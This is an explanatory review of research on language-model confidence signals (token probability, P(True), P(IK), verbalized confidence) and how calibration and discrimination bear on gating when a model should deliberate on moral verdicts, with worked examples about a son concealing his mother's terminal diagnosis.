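# Model confidence and uncertainty as triggers for deliberate moral reasoning

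## How a confidence signal could trigger deliberation

Large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can answer a question at once or write out a chain of reasoning first. People ask them about moral problems, such as lies to relatives or trouble with colleagues, and companies use similar models to judge whether requests are dangerous. In both cases, someone has to decide when the quick answer is good enough. Reasoning through every question is slow and expensive, even if it seems cautious. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that the extra reasoning helps little on many queries and lowers accuracy on some.

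One proposal is for a model to reason only when its quick answer is uncertain. The model first gives a *fast answer*, a verdict without written-out reasoning. The verdict comes with a *signal*, a number meant to show how sure the model is. A rule called a *gate* compares that number with a cut-off. If the number is high enough, the fast answer stands. If it is too low, the gate *escalates* the case to *deliberation*, a slower second step that may confirm or change the verdict. Lewis-Lim and colleagues write the signal for question x as s(x) and the cut-off as τ. The fast answer stands when s(x) ≥ τ, and the model runs the question again with reasoning switched on when s(x) < τ.

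In their set-up, the same model does both jobs, but a larger model or a person can also do the deliberating. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tests a model that picks among fixed options in a single quick pass. The paper reports that the vendor advises acting automatically on confident answers and routing the rest to a human or a bigger model.

The gate triggers deliberation based only on the fast answer, without information about what deliberation would conclude. The scheme therefore depends on low confidence identifying the cases where deliberation is worthwhile.

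Psychologists studying a similar process in people call the sense that one's first answer is right the *feeling of rightness*, and theorize that a weak feeling prompts people to think again. In *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) had bilingual participants answer each moral dilemma twice, first immediately and then with as much time as they wanted. After the first answer, participants rated how certain they had felt on a seven-point scale. In both studies (150 and 121 people), those who felt less certain tended to rethink for longer and change their answers more often. Each extra point of certainty was associated with about one-third lower odds of a changed answer. It is less clear whether the feeling causes the rethinking. Reading the dilemmas in a foreign language weakened the feeling and increased changes of answer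 in the first study, but had no significant effect on either in the second.

A strong feeling of being right doesn't mean the answer is good. *Metacognition in moral decisions* (Vega, Mata and colleagues, 2021) found that extreme moral judgments came faster and felt more right than moderate ones.

### Where the number comes from

Take one question as an example. A man learns from the doctor that his elderly mother is dying, and he keeps it from her. Is he wrong to do so? Suppose the model's fast answer is "wrong". (The figures that follow are invented.)

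The signal that takes the least computation is the *token probability*. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigns 0.72 to "wrong" and 0.28 to "acceptable", 0.72 can serve as its confidence. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also use the margin between the two leading options, here 0.44, and for longer answers the *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned every token in its answer a probability of 1, and higher values mean less confidence.

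For *P(True)*, the experimenter shows the model its own verdict, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of "true". This takes a second pass through the model. For *verbalized confidence*, the experimenter asks the model to state its confidence, and it might reply "wrong, 85%". That figure may differ from the 0.72, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated numbers and token probabilities measure different things.

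Other signals measure how much answers vary. *Semantic entropy* is measured by asking a model the same question several times with some randomness in the output, grouping replies that mean the same thing, and calculating how widely the replies are spread across the groups. Ten replies might divide into seven that condemn the son, two that excuse him and one that says it depends on whether his mother had asked not to know. *Ensemble disagreement* is measured by asking several models, or several versions of one model, and counting how their answers divide, say three against two. Both methods need extra runs for every question, which reduces the computation a gate is supposed to save. Lewis-Lim and colleagues left sampling-based methods out of their tests for that reason.

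All these numbers describe a model's output. Experiments are needed to find out whether a value like 0.72 also gives any information about the chance that the verdict is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be informative in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination*, which psychologists usually call sensitivity, is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) applies both ideas to people and models.

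Five cases are enough to show how researchers compute each of them, though far too few to measure anything.

| Case | Confidence | Fast answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right |
| B | 0.90 | right |
| C | 0.85 | wrong |
| D | 0.70 | right |
| E | 0.60 | wrong |

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. If A, B and C form one bin, their average confidence is 0.90 and their accuracy is 2/3, a gap of 0.233. D and E form the other, with average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 1/2, a gap of 0.15. The ECE is therefore 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.15 = 0.20, where zero is a perfect score. The result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end, which is a long-standing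 criticism of the measure.

The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it most simply, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. One can compute it by counting pairs. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in every pair except D against C, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

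Subtracting 0.20 from every confidence in the table lowers the ECE from 0.20 to 0.04 with the same bins. The AUROC stays at 5/6 because the order of the cases doesn't change.

A gate that escalates every case below 0.80 picks D and E before the correction and all five cases after it, while a gate that escalates the least confident 20% picks E both times. A gate with a fixed threshold therefore needs calibration, since otherwise nobody knows what "below 0.80" means, but a gate that escalates a fixed share needs only the right ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) argues more generally that, for systems that may decline to answer, recalibration methods that stretch or squeeze the confidence scale do little to improve the choice of which answers to accept, because they rarely change the order of cases.

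In practice the division is a little less strict, because an engineer can compensate for bad calibration by tuning a threshold on labelled examples, as long as later cases resemble them. A gate that escalates a fixed share of cases, such as a fifth, may escalate too many on an easy day and too few on a hard one. Setting its cut-off also requires the spread of confidence scores. When questions arrive one at a time, Lewis-Lim and colleagues answer the first 20 directly and then keep resetting the cut-off to the chosen percentile of the scores so far.

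A model can be well calibrated and still have no discrimination. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compares two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is near zero, but its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. Model B has an accuracy of 80%, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.16, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so it is clearly the better model for a gate.

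*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a real example close to Model A. It tested probes, small predictors meant to flag one rare kind of error about facts that change over time. The probes had an ECE below 0.02 and an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66, so their calibration was excellent but they had little or no ability to tell which cases contained the error. A probe that gave the average error rate for every question would be, in the paper's words, "perfectly calibrated yet useless for gating".

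*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes the reverse, a person who claims 99% confidence in every wrong answer but whose ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A gate that ranks answers by confidence could work with such a person, but a 90% threshold would let every mistake through. In the tests of Jev, the open model Gemma had a milder version of this problem, with an average confidence of 93.6% and an accuracy of 72.8%.

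### What a better ranking is worth

Suppose a model's fast answers are right in 900 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 100, and the budget allows deliberation on 200 cases. Suppose also that, in the cases where the model deliberates, it corrects 70% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

If a gate picks its 200 cases at random, 20 of them are errors. Deliberation corrects 14 of those and makes 9 of the 180 right answers wrong, a net gain of 5 right answers. If the gate's signal is informative enough that 60 of the 200 cases are errors, deliberation corrects 42 and makes 7 of the 140 right answers wrong, a net gain of 35.

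| Cases sent to deliberation | Errors caught | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain | Right answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 20 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 905 |
| 200 by an informative signal | 60 | 42 | 7 | 35 | 935 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 45 | 25 | 925 |
| Exactly the 100 errors | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 970 |

The informative gate does better than deliberating on everything, with a fifth of the deliberation, because it doesn't reconsider 760 answers that were already right. The random gate also improves accuracy slightly, so an improvement alone doesn't show that a gate's signal is informative. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore compare every signal with a random baseline, the weighted average of the accuracies with and without deliberation, which here is 0.8 × 0.900 + 0.2 × 0.925 = 0.905. The last row of the table is their *oracle*, a hypothetical gate that escalates exactly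 when the fast answer is wrong.

A signal can also lower accuracy. If it sends 200 cases to deliberation and only 13 of them are errors, deliberation spoils more correct answers than it repairs wrong ones. This could happen with a model that is most confident where it is most often wrong.

Of the 800 answers that the informative gate lets stand, 40 are wrong, so 95% are right. Random selection would leave 90% right, and a perfect ordering would leave 100%. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from a perfect ordering the selective classification gap, which is 5 percentage points here. They trace it to several causes, including a weak model, a bad ranking, too little test data, and labels that nobody could predict from the case itself.

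The weakest assumption in the example is that the 70% stays constant across confidence levels. Low-confidence errors may be easier to repair than confident ones, or they may be cases that further thinking can't settle. Escalating on low confidence is the best policy only if low confidence also marks the cases where deliberation helps most. The right cut-off depends on the burden of an escalation compared with the harm of an uncaught error.

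In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested the link between discrimination and gain in a setting far from ethics. Small decision models chose the next command in the video game Doom, and a slower reasoning model answered the 30% of questions on which they were least confident. Among five models of similar accuracy, AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The model at 0.89 gained 15 percentage points over random escalation. The two at about 0.6 gained nothing, although they were the most accurate of the untrained models. Calibration was a poor guide, since the two best-calibrated models had AUROCs of only 0.68 and 0.70. Across nine models, each tested with the options in two orders, the rank correlation between AUROC and gain was 0.87.

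This single-author preprint covers one game, and "correct" means agreement with a rule-based program under which exploring was never the right move. Still, the pattern matches what the arithmetic predicts.

The model with the best AUROC was at chance (0.52) when Bailo compared right and wrong answers within the same kind of situation. Its confidence was high in fights, which it handled well, and low when the right move was to leave, which it handled badly. This may matter for moral cases, where a model could be unsure about medical dilemmas in general but unable to tell its good medical verdicts from its bad ones. A gate using that confidence signal would still help if most of the errors were medical, but it would trigger deliberation on medical dilemmas without identifying which verdicts were wrong.

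### What "correct" means for a moral verdict

To calculate ECE or AUROC, we need to know which answers were right. That is not obvious in the case of the son and his dying mother, and one could use at least four standards to decide it.

Under an *expert label*, the verdict counts as right if, for example, a panel of medical ethicists agrees with it. Under the *majority view*, it counts as right if most people agree. If the standard is the *share of people* on each side, and 60% condemn the son while 40% do not, the ideal output is that split. If the standard is *what the model would conclude on reflection*, the fast answer counts as right when it matches that conclusion.

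The same confidence scores can be well calibrated against one standard and badly calibrated against another. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of 100 questions, and a model always takes the majority side with a confidence of 0.60. Its confidence exactly matches the share of people who agree with it. Measured against the majority view, the model is right every time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. If experts side with the majority on 75 of the questions, the ECE against their labels is 0.15. If the model would keep 90 of its verdicts after reflection, the ECE against that standard is 0.30.

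Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the effect on real votes in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. Their data concern language, not morals. For each pair of sentences, 100 people had judged whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A predictor that reproduced the vote shares exactly had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 against the majority label, while RoBERTa, a small language model of the time, had a lower ECE of 0.14. A standard correction reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, so most of the apparent improvement had little to do with human uncertainty.

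Moral data of this kind exist too. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with 51,776 judgments in all. The agreement among commenters runs from an even split to unanimity. One can call the near-unanimous ones *clear cases* and those on which informed people divide *contested cases*. A majority label treats the two alike, so a dilemma decided by 51% of commenters gets the same kind of answer key as one decided by 99%. When the researchers asked models for repeated verdicts, the proportions matched the human ones well on clear cases. Near an even split they were off by about 0.3, and the models often settled on a single answer, usually "acceptable". Under the majority standard, some of those one-sided verdicts would simply count as right. (The majority in question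 is also that of one forum's commenters, which is some way from the public at large.)

The purpose of a gate depends on which standard is used. On an even split, a model that tracked the shares accurately would report low confidence, and the gate would escalate, even though there is no error to repair by the share standard. There may well be one by the expert standard. The reflection standard fits the gate best because it registers whether deliberation would have changed the verdict, and it needs no human labels. But it measures only whether the model agrees with itself, so a model with the same bias in its fast and slow answers would score perfectly.

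### Three sources of doubt

A confidence of 0.72 gives no hint of why the model is unsure, and the reason bears on what should happen next.

The uncertainty may be about facts, such as whether the mother once said she would not want to know, or whether she has weeks or years to live. Deliberation can show that these facts matter but cannot supply them, so the sensible next step may be to ask the user.

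The facts may also be complete, with the doubt being about which values apply and how much weight each deserves: honesty, the mother's chance to put her affairs in order, the wish to spare her fear. Written-out reasoning can help most here, since it can bring in a consideration that the fast answer left out. High confidence also deserves some suspicion in these cases. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models cite for their verdicts into 60 groups. The ten groups that models cited most made up 81.6% of all the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% for the ten that people cited most. A model's confidence might therefore be high because few values influenced its answer, but this is a guess, as the study looked at justifications and did not measure confidence.

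The remaining source is disagreement among people. Someone can know all the facts about the son, have a settled view of the values, and still be aware that four in ten others would judge differently, which more reasoning does not change. Rabanser and Papernot call the general form of this *Bayes noise*, the part of the error that remains even for the best possible predictor because the input does not determine the label.

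A token probability of 0.55 could reflect a missing fact, a difficult weighing of values, or a divided public. Reading sampled replies helps a little in telling these apart, because "it depends on whether she asked" suggests a missing fact and "honesty matters more here" suggests a weighing of values. A gate that reduces the replies to a single number loses this information and triggers the same second step in all three cases.

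## Do language models know when they are wrong, and what does post-training change?

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In *post-training*, developers turn the model into an assistant, usually by training it on example replies and then on people's judgments of which replies are better. The model's confidence can mean different things before and after post-training.

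The early evidence was encouraging, and most of it came from models that had only been pretrained. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the paper's tests and terms.

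### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues drew questions from several collections, including BIG Bench, a large and varied set of tasks, and MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. The model saw each question with lettered options and answered with a letter, so the probability it gave to "B" was its confidence in option B. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic problems they found hard and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size on almost every task, and it usually improved further when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, there was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so a model's confidence isn't necessarily reliable on the tasks it does well.

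The good results depended on the question format. The model has to see the answer options; otherwise its probability is spread over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't fix this. "None of the above" requires a model to judge whether each of the other options is right on its own, rather than only compare them.

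### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) tests that judgment directly. The researchers first tried it on human-written answers, pairing the correct answer to each BIG Bench question with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

They then asked the models whether their own answers were correct on trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, programming tasks and passages with a missing word. This is harder, because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible. Models of every size were better at spotting errors in answers from smaller models, which is a reason to have a larger model check the fast answer in a gate.

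Without solved examples, P(True) was badly calibrated and often sat near 50%, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding 20 solved examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped more on short answers than on long ones. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size.

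### Predicting success before answering

The paper's other measure is *P(IK)*, short for "I know", the probability that the model knows the answer. The model doesn't have to answer first, which makes the measure attractive for a gate. Language models don't produce this number unaided, so Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer and trained the whole model to predict its own success. They sampled 30 answers to each question from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained that question 20 times labeled "knows" and 10 times labeled "doesn't know", so the model learned to output about two-thirds.

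This worked well on new trivia questions, where the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated. Other kinds of questions were a harder test.

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words in passages | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
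| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The first four rows show the four training tasks, so neither column's training included the mathematics problems. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) carried over to arithmetic but was only slightly better than guessing on missing words and the mathematics problems.

Calibration suffered more than ranking did. On the missing-word task, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to almost everything, so a gate with a fixed threshold would have escalated nearly every case. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 for a model that always gives 50% confidence. Training on more tasks turned the general underconfidence on the mathematics problems into overconfidence.

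P(IK) changed in response to information in the prompt. The largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. In the mathematics problems, correct hints raised P(IK) the most, wrong hints also raised it somewhat, and hints from a different problem lowered it.

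To test whether this is self-knowledge or just a sense of which questions are hard, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. P(IK) therefore seems to partly reflect what the particular model knows, but the difference is only about six percentage points. A gate doesn't need self-knowledge as long as the hard questions are the ones the model gets wrong.

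A model's claims about what it knows may also differ from what it can answer. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal, but when the question began by asking whether it knew the answer, it said it didn't. Further training made the two replies agree.

### What post-training did to GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known plot of how post-training can affect calibration. The plot covers a subset of MMLU and uses the probability that the model gave to each of the four lettered options. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose about tenfold after post-training, from 0.007 to 0.074.

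Those plots cover one model on one benchmark, and they show calibration, not how well the model's confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones. An average gap of seven percentage points is also not severe. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer to a US medical licensing exam question a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. Post-training also raised GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA a good deal, so it did not make the model worse in general.

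A later experiment narrows down which part of post-training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the pretrained original, a version trained to imitate example replies, and a version that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The paper also found good calibration in pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer, which fits poorly with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that calibration improves with size. However, the paper measured calibration by grouping whole sampled answers by meaning, while the earlier tests mostly used the probability of an answer letter.

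### Why preferred answers become too probable

A model might answer 100 questions that look alike to it, each with options A and B. A is right on 70 of them, and the model gives A the same probability q every time.

In pretraining, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If one of two possible tokens comes next 70% of the time, and the model gives it probability q, the average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.70, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at q = 0.99. A loss is called *proper* if its average is lowest when the stated probability matches the true frequency.

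Now suppose training gives one point for each right answer and zero otherwise. The average score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is 0.58 at q = 0.70 and about 0.70 at q = 0.99. It is highest at q = 1, where the model always answers A, even though A is wrong on 30 questions. Training on human ratings has much the same effect if the raters prefer A.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Just Ask for Calibration* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on people's preferences, favours putting probability on the preferred answer over matching a model's probabilities to how often each answer is right. Developers usually penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, so its probabilities become more extreme without all going to 0 or 1.

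### Repairing the scale with a temperature

If post-training has made all probabilities too extreme by a similar amount, a single adjustment can correct them. *Temperature scaling* raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on an RLHF version of their model, which at first looked badly miscalibrated. The same setting, T = 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

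With two options, the calculation is easiest in odds. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give odds of 19 to 1. Raising 19 to the power 1/2.5 gives odds of about 3.25 to 1, or a probability of about 0.76.

| Confidence before | Odds before | Odds after (T = 2.5) | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 6.28 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 3.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.18 | 0.54 |

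With two options, the correction always keeps the rows in the same order of confidence, because it divides the logarithm of the odds by a positive number. The AUROC therefore doesn't change. But a gate with a fixed cut-off of 0.80 would accept the first three answers before the correction and only the first one after it.

When questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change their order by confidence. For example, one question might have answer probabilities of 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01, and another 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12. At T = 2.5, the leading answer falls to 0.45 on the first question and 0.39 on the second, so the second becomes the less certain one. Moral verdicts in tests are often two-way choices, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". For these, temperature scaling can correct the threshold for deliberation but cannot change which cases rank as least certain.

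Post-training may also worsen the ranking. Tian and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, before and after RLHF, and found that its token probabilities generally got worse both in calibration and on a measure of ranking. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

### Asking for a number

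By 2023 the most widely used chat models often came without access to their token probabilities, so researchers began asking models to state their confidence. Tian and colleagues tested five of these models on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. They compared the percentages each model stated with an estimate of its own probabilities, which they made by sampling ten answers and counting how often the most common one appeared. The stated percentages were usually better calibrated. They improved further when the model had to list several guesses with a probability for each, much as people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

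The results on the science questions look less impressive for using confidence as a gate. The last two columns below give the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are dropped step by step (higher is better).

| Model | ECE, sampling | ECE, four stated guesses | Selective accuracy, sampling | Selective accuracy, four stated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
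| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Calibration improved for all five models, while selective accuracy improved slightly for one and fell for the rest. Some of the fall may come from worse answers, because the two methods don't always give the same answer and selective accuracy depends on accuracy as well as ranking. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated numbers were better in both respects. Still, cutting calibration error fourfold doesn't guarantee a better choice of cases.

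According to *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models' stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%. This clustering is a problem even for a gate that only needs to rank answers, because if half of all answers come with "90%", any choice among them is arbitrary.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on science questions from high-school to expert level. The models' confidence hardly depended on how difficult the questions were. GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.9 percentage points on high-school biology, where it was right 95% of the time, and 48.5 points on expert chemistry, where it was right 35% of the time. The models also stated more confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, although their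 accuracy was similar.

One remedy was to ask the model for its confidence separately from its answers. It first estimated how many of ten questions it could get right, then answered them in another prompt. GPT-4o's error fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points on expert chemistry but rose from 2.9 to 6.1 on high-school biology. The estimate covers all ten questions together, so an engineer can use it to identify a hard batch, but a gate can't use it to choose which questions to escalate.

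### Recent models

Current models are more accurate, but their confidence does not always match their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic problems from the US law school admission test, and most were underconfident on easier ones. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect.

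The researchers wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the actual age. Official life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the stated probability averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

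Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, did much better on this test than ordinary chat models. Their ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, though the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy (54.2% and 52.8%). The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Reasoning models also rounded less, giving multiples of five 61% of the time, compared with 91% for chat models. Michael and colleagues had prompted all the models to reason step by step, so written-out reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, but the chat group did include some small or older models. Good calibration is also unusually easy on LifeEval, because a model that remembers the life tables can work out the right probability, whereas no such table gives the chance that a particular moral verdict is mistaken.

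Other tests from 2026 had worse results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence. Even a fairly accurate model can do worse than this baseline if it is overconfident. A model that is right 70% of the time but always claims 100% confidence scores 0.30, while random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.19. Two models beat the benchmark's human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better. On mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no well-calibrated model. For almost all of them,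 the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy came at high or very high confidence, where a confidence gate would accept the answer without further deliberation.

Reasoning does not always improve calibration. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), the expected calibration error of one small Llama model rose from 0.044 to 0.104 with a little reasoning but fell to 0.015 with a lot. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that also read images, reasoning mostly made confidence less calibrated when measured by token probabilities and better calibrated when measured by agreement between samples.

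*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a model's confidence can be badly calibrated and still rank right answers above wrong ones. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, a set of factual questions, and it got only 27% right. Its stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.529, but its AUROC was 0.812, so a gate that ranks cases could still use it. On an especially hard set of questions, a second model, Ministral-3-8B, was badly calibrated and also ranked its answers little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.531. Xi and colleagues also cite a comparison of 80 models by Tao and colleagues (2025), in which calibration was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

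### Training for calibrated confidence

Reasoning models are often trained with a reward of one point for a correct final answer and none for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a lucky guess receives one point whether the model's stated confidence is 95% or 40%.

The most direct remedy is to make the reward depend on the model's stated confidence. Xi and colleagues describe a method called RLCR, by Damani and colleagues (2025), that does this by adding a Brier term to the reward. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right and states a confidence c. The expected penalty is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is 0.30 at c = 1, about 0.27 at c = 0.95, and reaches its minimum of 0.21 at c = 0.70. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right, just as the pretraining loss favors accurate token probabilities.

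Xi and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple statistical predictor, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. They read that activity after the model finished reasoning and just before it answered. Across four sets of factual questions and two models, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. They then sampled Qwen3-14B's reasoning on trivia questions and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate. In one example, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow, and the probe lowered the confidence to 66%. A second model removed examples whose wording no longer fitted the new number, and the researchers trained the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B on the rest.

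The resulting model stated its own confidence without a probe. Its ECE was 0.024 on trivia, down from 0.178 for the original reasoning model, and 0.113 on other factual questions, down from 0.542. A variant that gave every answer to the same question the same confidence had a slightly lower ECE on the other questions, 0.099. Despite these large improvements, good calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes.

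The probe ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence on the same questions. It was much weaker at comparing several answers to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65. So it mostly detects which questions the model knows, as P(IK) seemed to do, and that is roughly the signal required for a gate. Like P(IK), it was less reliable on unfamiliar material. When the trivia-trained probe was applied to a set of mathematics problems, it still ranked cases usefully, but its probabilities were inaccurate.

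The probe is applied after the model has reasoned, and the retrained model also reasons before it states its confidence, so a gate can't use either signal to decide whether to trigger that reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after reasoning as separate estimates because the earlier one can't draw on what the reasoning turns up. A gate could still use confidence after reasoning to decide whether to escalate from a reasoning model to a human.

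### What carries over to moral verdicts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with an answer key. The mechanisms can apply to moral questions more easily than the numbers can.

Sharpening is the post-training change most likely to preserve the ranking of cases by confidence. Suppose a pretrained model's probabilities reflect how people divide, so that it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.60 for a son who keeps his mother's diagnosis from her and 0.90 for a case where people largely agree. If post-training sharpens both probabilities by an amount that a temperature of 2.5 would reverse, they rise to 0.73 and more than 0.99. They no longer match the shares of people on each side, but the contested case still ranks lower, so a gate that escalates the least confident share of cases would still select it.

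That reassurance holds only if post-training sharpens moral verdicts evenly, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a set of classifiers that rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. On safety-relevant prompts, this training acted directly on the verdicts a gate would have to assess, and it may have pushed some much further than others. No single temperature could undo that, and the order of cases by confidence might change too. The report's calibration plots don't show whether this happened, because they cover exam questions, which don't receive that kind of reward.

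P(True) can also be applied to moral questions, but its meaning changes. Kadavath and colleagues describe it as a question about accepted truth in the wider world, "according to humans", and acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate the truth from what humans say. For trivia this rarely matters. For a moral verdict, a high P(True) might mean only that most people would agree, so it fits the majority standard better than the expert one. The problem with "none of the above" may also arise in moral questions. A test that offers only "wrong" and "acceptable" forces the model to divide its probability between them, and adding "it depends" might not help if models underuse that option too, which none of these studies tested.

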